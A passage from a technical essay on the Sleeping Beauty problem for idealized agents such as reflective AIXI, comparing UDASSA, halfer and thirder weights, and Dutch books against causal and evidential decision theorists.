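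That count leaves out "Monday, heads" and "tails, Tuesday", which are just as legitimate. With those included, the weights are

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac14=\tfrac34,\qquad \tfrac14+\tfrac14=\tfrac12,\qquad \tfrac14+\tfrac12=\tfrac34$$

for heads-Monday, tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday. Heads then has a probability of 3/8 on waking and 3/5 once Beauty learns that it is Monday, which is neither Elga's answer nor Lewis's.

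### What the agent believed on Sunday

A better argument for the halfer total, which nobody made in the original discussion, is that waking eliminates none of the three programs. All three also reproduce everything Beauty saw on Sunday. In interstice's construction, the Tuesday agent receives Sunday's percepts too, when the environment feeds it the old record. So an agent that seems to be living through Sunday already has to consider that it may be the Tuesday agent, and its probability for heads is 1/(1 + a + b) both before and after waking.

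With a = b = 1, the agent would give heads 1/3 on Sunday, when halfers and thirders agree that the answer is 1/2. If we require 1/2 on Sunday, a + b must equal 1, and the agent also gives heads 1/2 on waking. This restates, in terms of programs, Lewis's argument that Beauty learns nothing relevant. The constraint a + b = 1 does not determine how the tails weight divides between the two days, so the probability of heads on Monday could still be anywhere from 1/2 to 1.

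A similar issue arose in the discussion of Steiner's later post. Steiner supposed that someone kills one of two copies, and argued that "copied" and "not copied" then become equally likely again because the survivor no longer needs a location bit. A commenter objected that each hypothesis describes a whole history of experience. Surviving rules out the hypothesis of being the copy that died, but the hypothesis of being the surviving copy still has half the weight of the hypothesis of never having been copied, so "not copied" has probability 2/3. The commenter is right about Solomonoff induction, because program lengths do not change as evidence comes in. So if the agent starts with Lewis's probabilities, it must also accept his 2/3 for heads once it learns that it is Monday.

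The definition of the prior does not make a + b equal 1, however, because program lengths depend on the universal machine. Changing the machine alters the length of the shortest description of anything by at most a constant number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two machines. A translator between two ordinary programming languages is far longer than the one bit for each tails awakening that separates the halfer and thirder answers, or Steiner's penalty for Tuesday, which is less than five bits.

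If the programs for the tails awakenings are each three bits longer than the one for heads, the probability of heads is 0.8. If they are each three bits shorter, it is 1/17. More data before the experiment would not help the agent choose between the three hypotheses if they all predict that data equally well. The agent's answer therefore depends on the choice of machine, and a halfer and a thirder can each choose one that supports their own answer.

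### UDASSA

A thirder can avoid the problem about Sunday by using programs that print the present contents of a memory and then stop. Sunday's memory then has one program for heads and one for tails, while the memory on waking has one for heads and two for tails. If the programs are equally long, the probability of heads falls from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on waking. UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption") works this way, but Solomonoff induction does not, because its programs may continue past the present.

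UDASSA applies the universal prior directly to observer-moments, periods of experience too short for any noticeable change. The weight of an observer-moment is the chance that a universal machine running a random program prints a description of it. In *Summary of UDASSA*, the programmer Hal Finney suspects that most of this weight comes from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe and one that selects the observer. Exact copies add weight, so UDASSA, like SIA, tends to favor worlds with more copies. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Wei Dai first proposed the theory on a mailing list, and Paul Christiano apparently reinvented it in 2011.

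The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who examined UDASSA at length in 2021, considers its strongest attraction to be that it can handle infinite worlds. Suppose that heads creates a million identical people in numbered rooms and tails creates infinitely many. SIA assigns probability 1 to tails, but that probability can't be divided equally among infinitely many people. Under UDASSA, people in rooms with long numbers get so little weight that the total stays finite. This weighting also limits how much probability a theory can gain just by predicting more observers.

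It may also help with Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form by chance and briefly have the same experiences as an ordinary person. Even if they vastly outnumber ordinary people, their locations may take so many bits to specify that you are probably not one of them. The physicist Markus Müller reaches a similar conclusion in *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), where he uses universal induction to work out what an observer should expect to experience next, including after duplication.

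But the same unequal weights look arbitrary in small cases. Carlsmith uses a machine whose programs have three possible symbols, so each extra symbol divides the weight by three. If the program specifies people by room number in binary, the person in room 1 gets 27 times the weight of an identical person in room 10. In Sleeping Beauty, numbering the days 0 and 1 gives the awakenings equal weight and heads a probability of 1/3. Numbering them 1 and 2 makes Tuesday's number one symbol longer, so b is 1/3 and the probability of heads rises to 3/7.

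A defender of UDASSA could reply that the shortest bridging rule surely does not use room numbers. Carlsmith agrees, but points out that nobody knows what it does use. For example, a rule that picks at random from the observers in a world would make Beauty a halfer. The shortest program might not have separate parts for the world and the observer, since it could save bits by using the same code for both. If observers differ little in weight, UDASSA loses some of its advantage over SIA in worlds with huge populations.

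Carlsmith remains open to the universal prior as a model of ideal reasoning, but trusts the independent arguments for 1/3 more than guesses about which program is shortest. That seems right for Sleeping Beauty, because plausible bridging rules give different answers and no one has shown which rule has the shortest program on a universal machine.

*Problems with the Universal Distribution* (Finney, 2005) discusses another of Dai's objections, that the universal distribution gives zero probability to a world containing a halting oracle. This is hard to defend unless one is certain that no such world exists. Reflective AIXI considers a wider range of worlds but does not escape the objection, because a reflective oracle cannot serve as a halting oracle. Dai had moved away from UDASSA by the time of *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (2007), and later named updateless decision theory as its replacement.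 An updateless agent chooses a complete plan in advance and does not revise it when it learns which observer it might be.

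## Sleeping Beauty: how the agent bets, and which decision rule fits

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time even though together they guarantee a loss. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock constructed one against halfers in 2004, and the 2018 post suggested that reflective AIXI would accept those bets.

### Hitchcock's bets

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, gives the payoffs in this form, where ε is a small sum that makes each bet slightly attractive.

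| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | −15 + 2ε | 15 + ε |
| Bet at each awakening | 10 + ε | −10 + ε |
| Total if Beauty accepts every bet | −5 + 3ε | −5 + 3ε |

If the coin lands tails, Beauty makes the waking bet twice. She wins 15 + ε on the Sunday bet and loses a total of 20 − 2ε on the two waking bets, for a net loss of about 5. She also loses about 5 if the coin lands heads.

The bookmaker must not profit from information that Beauty lacks. Hitchcock's bookmaker therefore goes to sleep when she does, loses the same memories, and offers the same bet at every awakening. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern proposed a Dutch book against thirders that breaks this condition. Beauty bets 15 on heads on Sunday, and on Monday she takes a bet that loses 20 on heads and wins 10 on tails. If the bookmaker offers this second bet only on Monday, she loses about 5 either way. But a Beauty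 who knows the scheme can tell from the offer that it is Monday, so her probability for heads returns to 1/2 and she refuses. If the bookmaker offers the bet on Tuesday too, she gains about 5 on tails.

interstice treated Hitchcock's waking bet as a game between two copies of reflective AIXI with halfer beliefs. Let p be the probability that this copy accepts, and q the probability that the other copy accepts if the coin lands tails. Including the Sunday bet, the expected total is

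$$\tfrac12\big[(-15+2\varepsilon)+p(10+\varepsilon)\big]+\tfrac12\big[(15+\varepsilon)+(p+q)(-10+\varepsilon)\big]$$
$$=\;\tfrac{3\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac12\big[2\varepsilon p+q(-10+\varepsilon)\big]$$

Accepting raises this total by ε whatever q is, so each copy accepts. The total is then −5 + 3ε, whereas it would be 3ε/2 if both refused. The copies are in a prisoner's dilemma, and as causal reasoners they defect. An agent that ignored its successor's rewards would also accept, since ignoring them only removes the term in q.

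interstice inferred that an agent that foresaw all this would refuse the Sunday bet. The post's author replied that this depends on the terms. If Beauty gets the waking bets only by accepting the Sunday bet, then accepting is worth −5 + 3ε and refusing is worth 0, so she refuses. If the waking bets come anyway, her later selves will accept them. Refusing on Sunday is then worth −5 + 3ε/2 and accepting is worth −5 + 3ε, so she accepts. Her average loss comes entirely from the waking bets. The Sunday bet only turns a gamble between winning 10 and losing 20 into a certain loss of 5.

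Neither of them considered that, in interstice's construction, an agent that seems to be living through Sunday may be the Tuesday agent watching a replay, in which its choices change nothing. A causal reasoner ignores that possibility when deciding on the Sunday bet. If heads-Monday, tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday have weights 1, a and b, it bets at heads-to-tails odds of 1 to a on Sunday and 1 to a + b on waking. With a = b = 1/2, it bets on Sunday as if heads had probability 2/3, so it refuses Hitchcock's Sunday bet and avoids the sure loss. It still accepts the waking bet and loses 5 on average. If a = b, no stakes for these two bets produce a sure loss. These results are an extrapolation from the construction. The original discussion assumed that the agent bets on the coin at even odds on Sunday, as the philosophers' arguments do.

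### Which beliefs are safe under which rule

Steiner's assignment gives heads a probability of 0.49, so his agent would value Hitchcock's waking bet at −0.2 + ε and refuse it if ε is small. The bookmaker can respond by raising the prize. Let the waking bet pay 11 on heads and −10 on tails, and let the Sunday bet pay −15.4 on heads and 15.6 on tails. The Sunday bet is worth 0.1, and the waking bet is worth

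$$0.49\times 11-0.51\times 10=0.29$$

A causal agent accepts both and loses 4.4 either way.

The same method works for any probability of heads h above 1/3. Suppose the waking bet wins the agent W on heads and loses it L on tails. A causal agent accepts if hW is greater than (1 − h)L. The bookmaker can combine this bet with an even-odds Sunday bet to guarantee a loss if W is less than 2L, because the agent loses L twice on tails. Some stakes meet both conditions when (1 − h)/h is less than 2, that is, when h is above 1/3. If h is below 1/3, the bookmaker reverses the bets, so the agent avoids a guaranteed loss only if h is exactly 1/3.

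Evidential reasoners need different beliefs. An evidential halfer expects her other self to make the same choice, so she counts the loss on tails twice and refuses Hitchcock's waking bet. But Briggs found a Dutch book against evidential thirders. Its Sunday bet pays 15 + 2ε on heads and −15 + ε on tails, and its waking bet pays −20 + ε on heads and 5 + ε on tails. The total loss from accepting every bet is again 5 − 3ε. Each kind of agent expects the following gain from accepting the waking bets.

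| Agent | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| Causal halfer | ε | −7.5 + ε |
| Causal thirder | −3.33 + ε | −3.33 + ε |
| Evidential halfer | −5 + 1.5ε | −5 + 1.5ε |
| Evidential thirder | −10 + 1.67ε | 1.67ε |

Three figures in Briggs's thesis differ from these values and look like slips. For Hitchcock's bet, the thesis has 3ε for the causal halfer and −10 + 3ε for the evidential halfer. For the other bet, it has 3ε for the evidential thirder. All three figures have the right sign, so the conclusions don't change.

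Causal thirders and evidential halfers refuse both waking bets, and Briggs proved that no other Dutch book catches them either, provided that Beauty has the same information at every awakening. In a world W with N awakenings, a thirder multiplies the world's probability by N and a causal reasoner counts the payoff X once. A halfer leaves the probability alone and an evidential reasoner counts the payoff N times. Either way, the agent accepts if

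$$\sum_W P(W)\,N_W\,X_W>0$$

Someone who bets like this is in the same position as someone who bets once in each world with the stakes scaled up. By a standard theorem, the second person is safe from Dutch books. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) uses the pairing to defend halfing, arguing that CDT is unsuitable for Beauty's problem.

The two safe pairings are the ends of a continuous range. Let r be the amount by which accepting the waking bet raises the agent's probability that its other self accepts. It is 0 for a causal reasoner and 1 for an evidential reasoner who is sure that both selves choose alike. The loss on tails then counts 1 + r times, and the same calculation as before shows that the only safe probability for heads is

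$$h=\frac{1+r}{3+r}$$

This is 1/3 when r = 0 and 1/2 when r = 1. An evidential halfer can still be exploited if she considers her other self only likely to agree with her.

Briggs's halfer is a double halfer, who keeps heads at 1/2 after learning that it is Monday. Kai Draper and Joel Pust pointed out that a bookmaker can exploit Lewis's increase to 2/3 whichever decision rule Beauty follows. For example, the bookmaker offers her a bet on Sunday that pays −15 on heads and 15 on tails, plus a small sweetener. On Monday, once she knows the day, the bookmaker offers a second bet that pays 12 on heads and −18 on tails. She values it at 8 − 6 = 2 and accepts, so she loses about 3 overall whichever way the coin lands. No bet is offered on Tuesday, so correlation between her choices doesn't help her. The argument applies to reflective AIXI if it starts with Lewis's probabilities, because it then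 has to accept the 2/3.

### A book against evidential reasoners

Briggs's guarantee fails once the awakenings differ in some trivial way. In Conitzer's (2015) *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, the researchers wake Beauty on both days, with the usual memory loss in between. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite color from Monday's. Beauty makes one bet before the experiment and another whenever she wakes in a white or black room.

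| | Second coin: grey | Second coin: opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | 22 | −20 |
| Each bet in a white or black room | −24 | 9 |
| Number of such bets | 1 | 2 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. It could be Monday with grey to follow, Monday with black to follow, or Tuesday after a black Monday. Halfers and thirders both give each possibility probability 1/3, because Beauty wakes twice in every world and sees white exactly once in each of these three. A causal reasoner values the bet at 6 − 8 = −2 and refuses. An evidential reasoner thinks that accepting in white means accepting in black too, so she doubles the 9 and values the bet at 12 − 8 = 4. She accepts and loses 2 overall.

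According to Conitzer, halfing and EDT each involve a mistake about repeated awakenings, and the two mistakes cancel only if all the awakenings where Beauty would choose alike are also indistinguishable to her. Beauty can tell a white room from a black one, so her beliefs no longer offset the double counting. When she sees white, she also rules out the world with a black room and a grey room, which is still relevant because it is the one where accepting in black loses money.

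She could escape by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this implausible, especially if a brain scan has shown that the color of a room does not affect her decisions. The link does not need to be strong. If accepting in white raises the probability of accepting in black by r, the bet is worth 6r − 2, which is positive for any r above 1/3. Memory loss is not essential, since two similar people who share a bank account can lose money in the same way, though Conitzer concedes that it is less clear their loss would be irrational. The argument does not cover cases where an act is evidence about something other than a similar choice, such as a brain lesion.

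### Consistent choices and the best plan

An agent can avoid Dutch books, which guarantee a loss, and still do badly. A stronger test is whether it follows the ex ante optimal policy, the plan with the highest expected utility judged before the situation begins. Jessica Taylor, one of the inventors of reflective oracles, proved in 2016 that CDT with SIA passes half of this test in memoryless environments, where a choice can depend only on what the agent currently observes.

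In Taylor's setting, SIA weights each state the agent might be in by the expected number of times its policy brings it there. A policy is consistent if every action it might take maximizes expected utility under those weights, with the agent's behavior at all other moments held fixed. The theorem is that every optimal policy is consistent. If a policy is changed to pick one action slightly more often and another slightly less often, total expected utility changes by the difference in expected utility between the two actions at each state, weighted by the expected number of visits and summed over states. SIA compares the two actions using the same sum. So if the agent preferred the first action, the small change would improve the policy, and the policy could not have been optimal.

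Consistency does not guarantee optimality, however. Wei Dai gave the example of a forgetful driver who passes two identical intersections. Exiting at the first is worth 1, exiting at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. If the driver continues with probability c each time, the plan is worth

$$U(c)=(1-c)\cdot 1+c(1-c)\cdot 0+c^2\cdot 2=1-c+2c^2$$

SIA gives the first intersection a weight of 1 and the second a weight of c. The advantage of continuing is 2c − 1 at the first and 2 at the second, so the weighted total is

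$$(2c-1)+2c=4c-1$$

which is the slope of U. Always continuing is consistent and worth 2. But always exiting is also consistent, because a driver who always exits must be at the first intersection, and continuing just once would lead to an exit at the second for 0. Continuing a quarter of the time is consistent too, and is worth 7/8, the lowest value of any plan. Which of these a causal agent follows could depend on its oracle, as with Eve's choice.

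An evidential halfer finds the best plan here because she assumes that whatever value of c she chooses applies at both intersections. Caspar Oesterheld extended Taylor's result to evidential halfers, but only for cases where an act gives no evidence about choices made under different observations. This excludes Conitzer's rooms. A causal thirder doesn't face a trap like the driver's in Hitchcock's waking bet. If Beauty accepts with probability p at each awakening, her expected payoff is p(−5 + 1.5ε), and only p = 0 is consistent.

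Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, asked whether a similar match is possible when the agent's choices are linked to something other than exact copies. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and the agent can also take a visible thousand dollars. A causal agent normally takes both. But suppose it thinks it is equally likely to be a simulation that the predictor runs to make its forecast. Taking one box is then better by

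$$0.5\times 1{,}000{,}000-0.5\times 1{,}000=499{,}500$$

dollars, because a simulated choice causes the predictor to fill the box. Cooper and colleagues found self-locating beliefs that make the optimal policy consistent whenever the dependence on the agent's policy is smooth enough. For some dependences that jump suddenly, no reasonable beliefs of this kind always work.

### Changing the agent's beliefs or its decision rule

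One way to repair reflective AIXI is to keep its causal decision rule and give it Elga's probabilities, with a = b = 1. These probabilities are safe for a causal agent when Beauty wakes and after she learns that it is Monday. The agent also assigns heads probability 1/3 on Sunday, but it still bets at even odds then because its choices in a replay have no effect.

This repair is hard to extend from Beauty to all possible worlds. Without location bits, the weights of worlds full of copies would add up to infinity, so they could not serve as probabilities. The coordinate rule keeps location bits and still gives a = b = 1, but only if the two days' addresses are equally long.

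The alternative is to keep halfer beliefs and let the agent treat its own acts as evidence. Wyeth and Hutter note that joint AIXI already follows a kind of EDT, but its actions come from a process outside its hypotheses. Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI uses a reflective oracle to remove this mismatch. It plans only one step ahead and predicts its later actions. This helps a robot whose hardware sometimes fails, because the robot can learn that it misbehaves in radioactive rooms. But it can make the agent too cautious. An agent that could easily swim to a better island may stay where it is because it isn't sure it would swim once in the water.

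Wyeth tried to prove that self-reflective AIXI acts almost optimally if it is confident enough that it will keep following its own rule. He marks the theorem as "currently broken" because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it would not take. He doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

Wyeth does not discuss Sleeping Beauty, and Meulemans and colleagues motivate their evidential agent with the twin prisoner's dilemma, so applying either agent to Beauty is an extrapolation. If the agent expects its other self to make the same choice, it refuses Hitchcock's waking bet. At those stakes, even a weak link between the two choices is enough, because the strength of the link, r, only has to exceed about ε/5. But a bookmaker can raise the prize, and then a halfer is safe only if r = 1.

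Actions that the agent would not take could also cause trouble here. Suppose the agent is almost certain that it will accept the bet. The most likely explanation for a refusal might then be a glitch that didn't affect the other copy, so refusing would be little evidence that the other copy refuses. Then r would be close to 0, and the agent would bet like a causal halfer. Wyeth's agent gives every finite history a nonzero probability, so the comparison is always defined, but he leaves open what happens when an action's probability gets very close to zero.

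The theory of Meulemans and colleagues gives some reason to expect a strong link. It measures the similarity of two agents by how well their programs compress together, and Beauty's two selves run the same program. Under a Solomonoff prior, the agent's policy and its environment always share some information. They also prove that their agents converge on a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. This does not guarantee that r equals 1, and Beauty may have only one or two awakenings to converge.

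Even perfect correlation would not protect the agent from a bet offered after it learns the day. The replay on Sunday does not help an evidential agent, because its choice in a replay is evidence of what the original chose. With a = b = 1/2, it therefore bets at even odds on Sunday, and on Monday it bets as if heads had probability 2/3, the combination that Draper and Pust exploit. To be safe both on waking and after learning that it is Monday, an evidential agent needs the double halfer's weights, a = 1 and b = 0, which leave no chance of being the Tuesday agent. A causal agent needs a = b = 1, which are compatible with ordinary updating.
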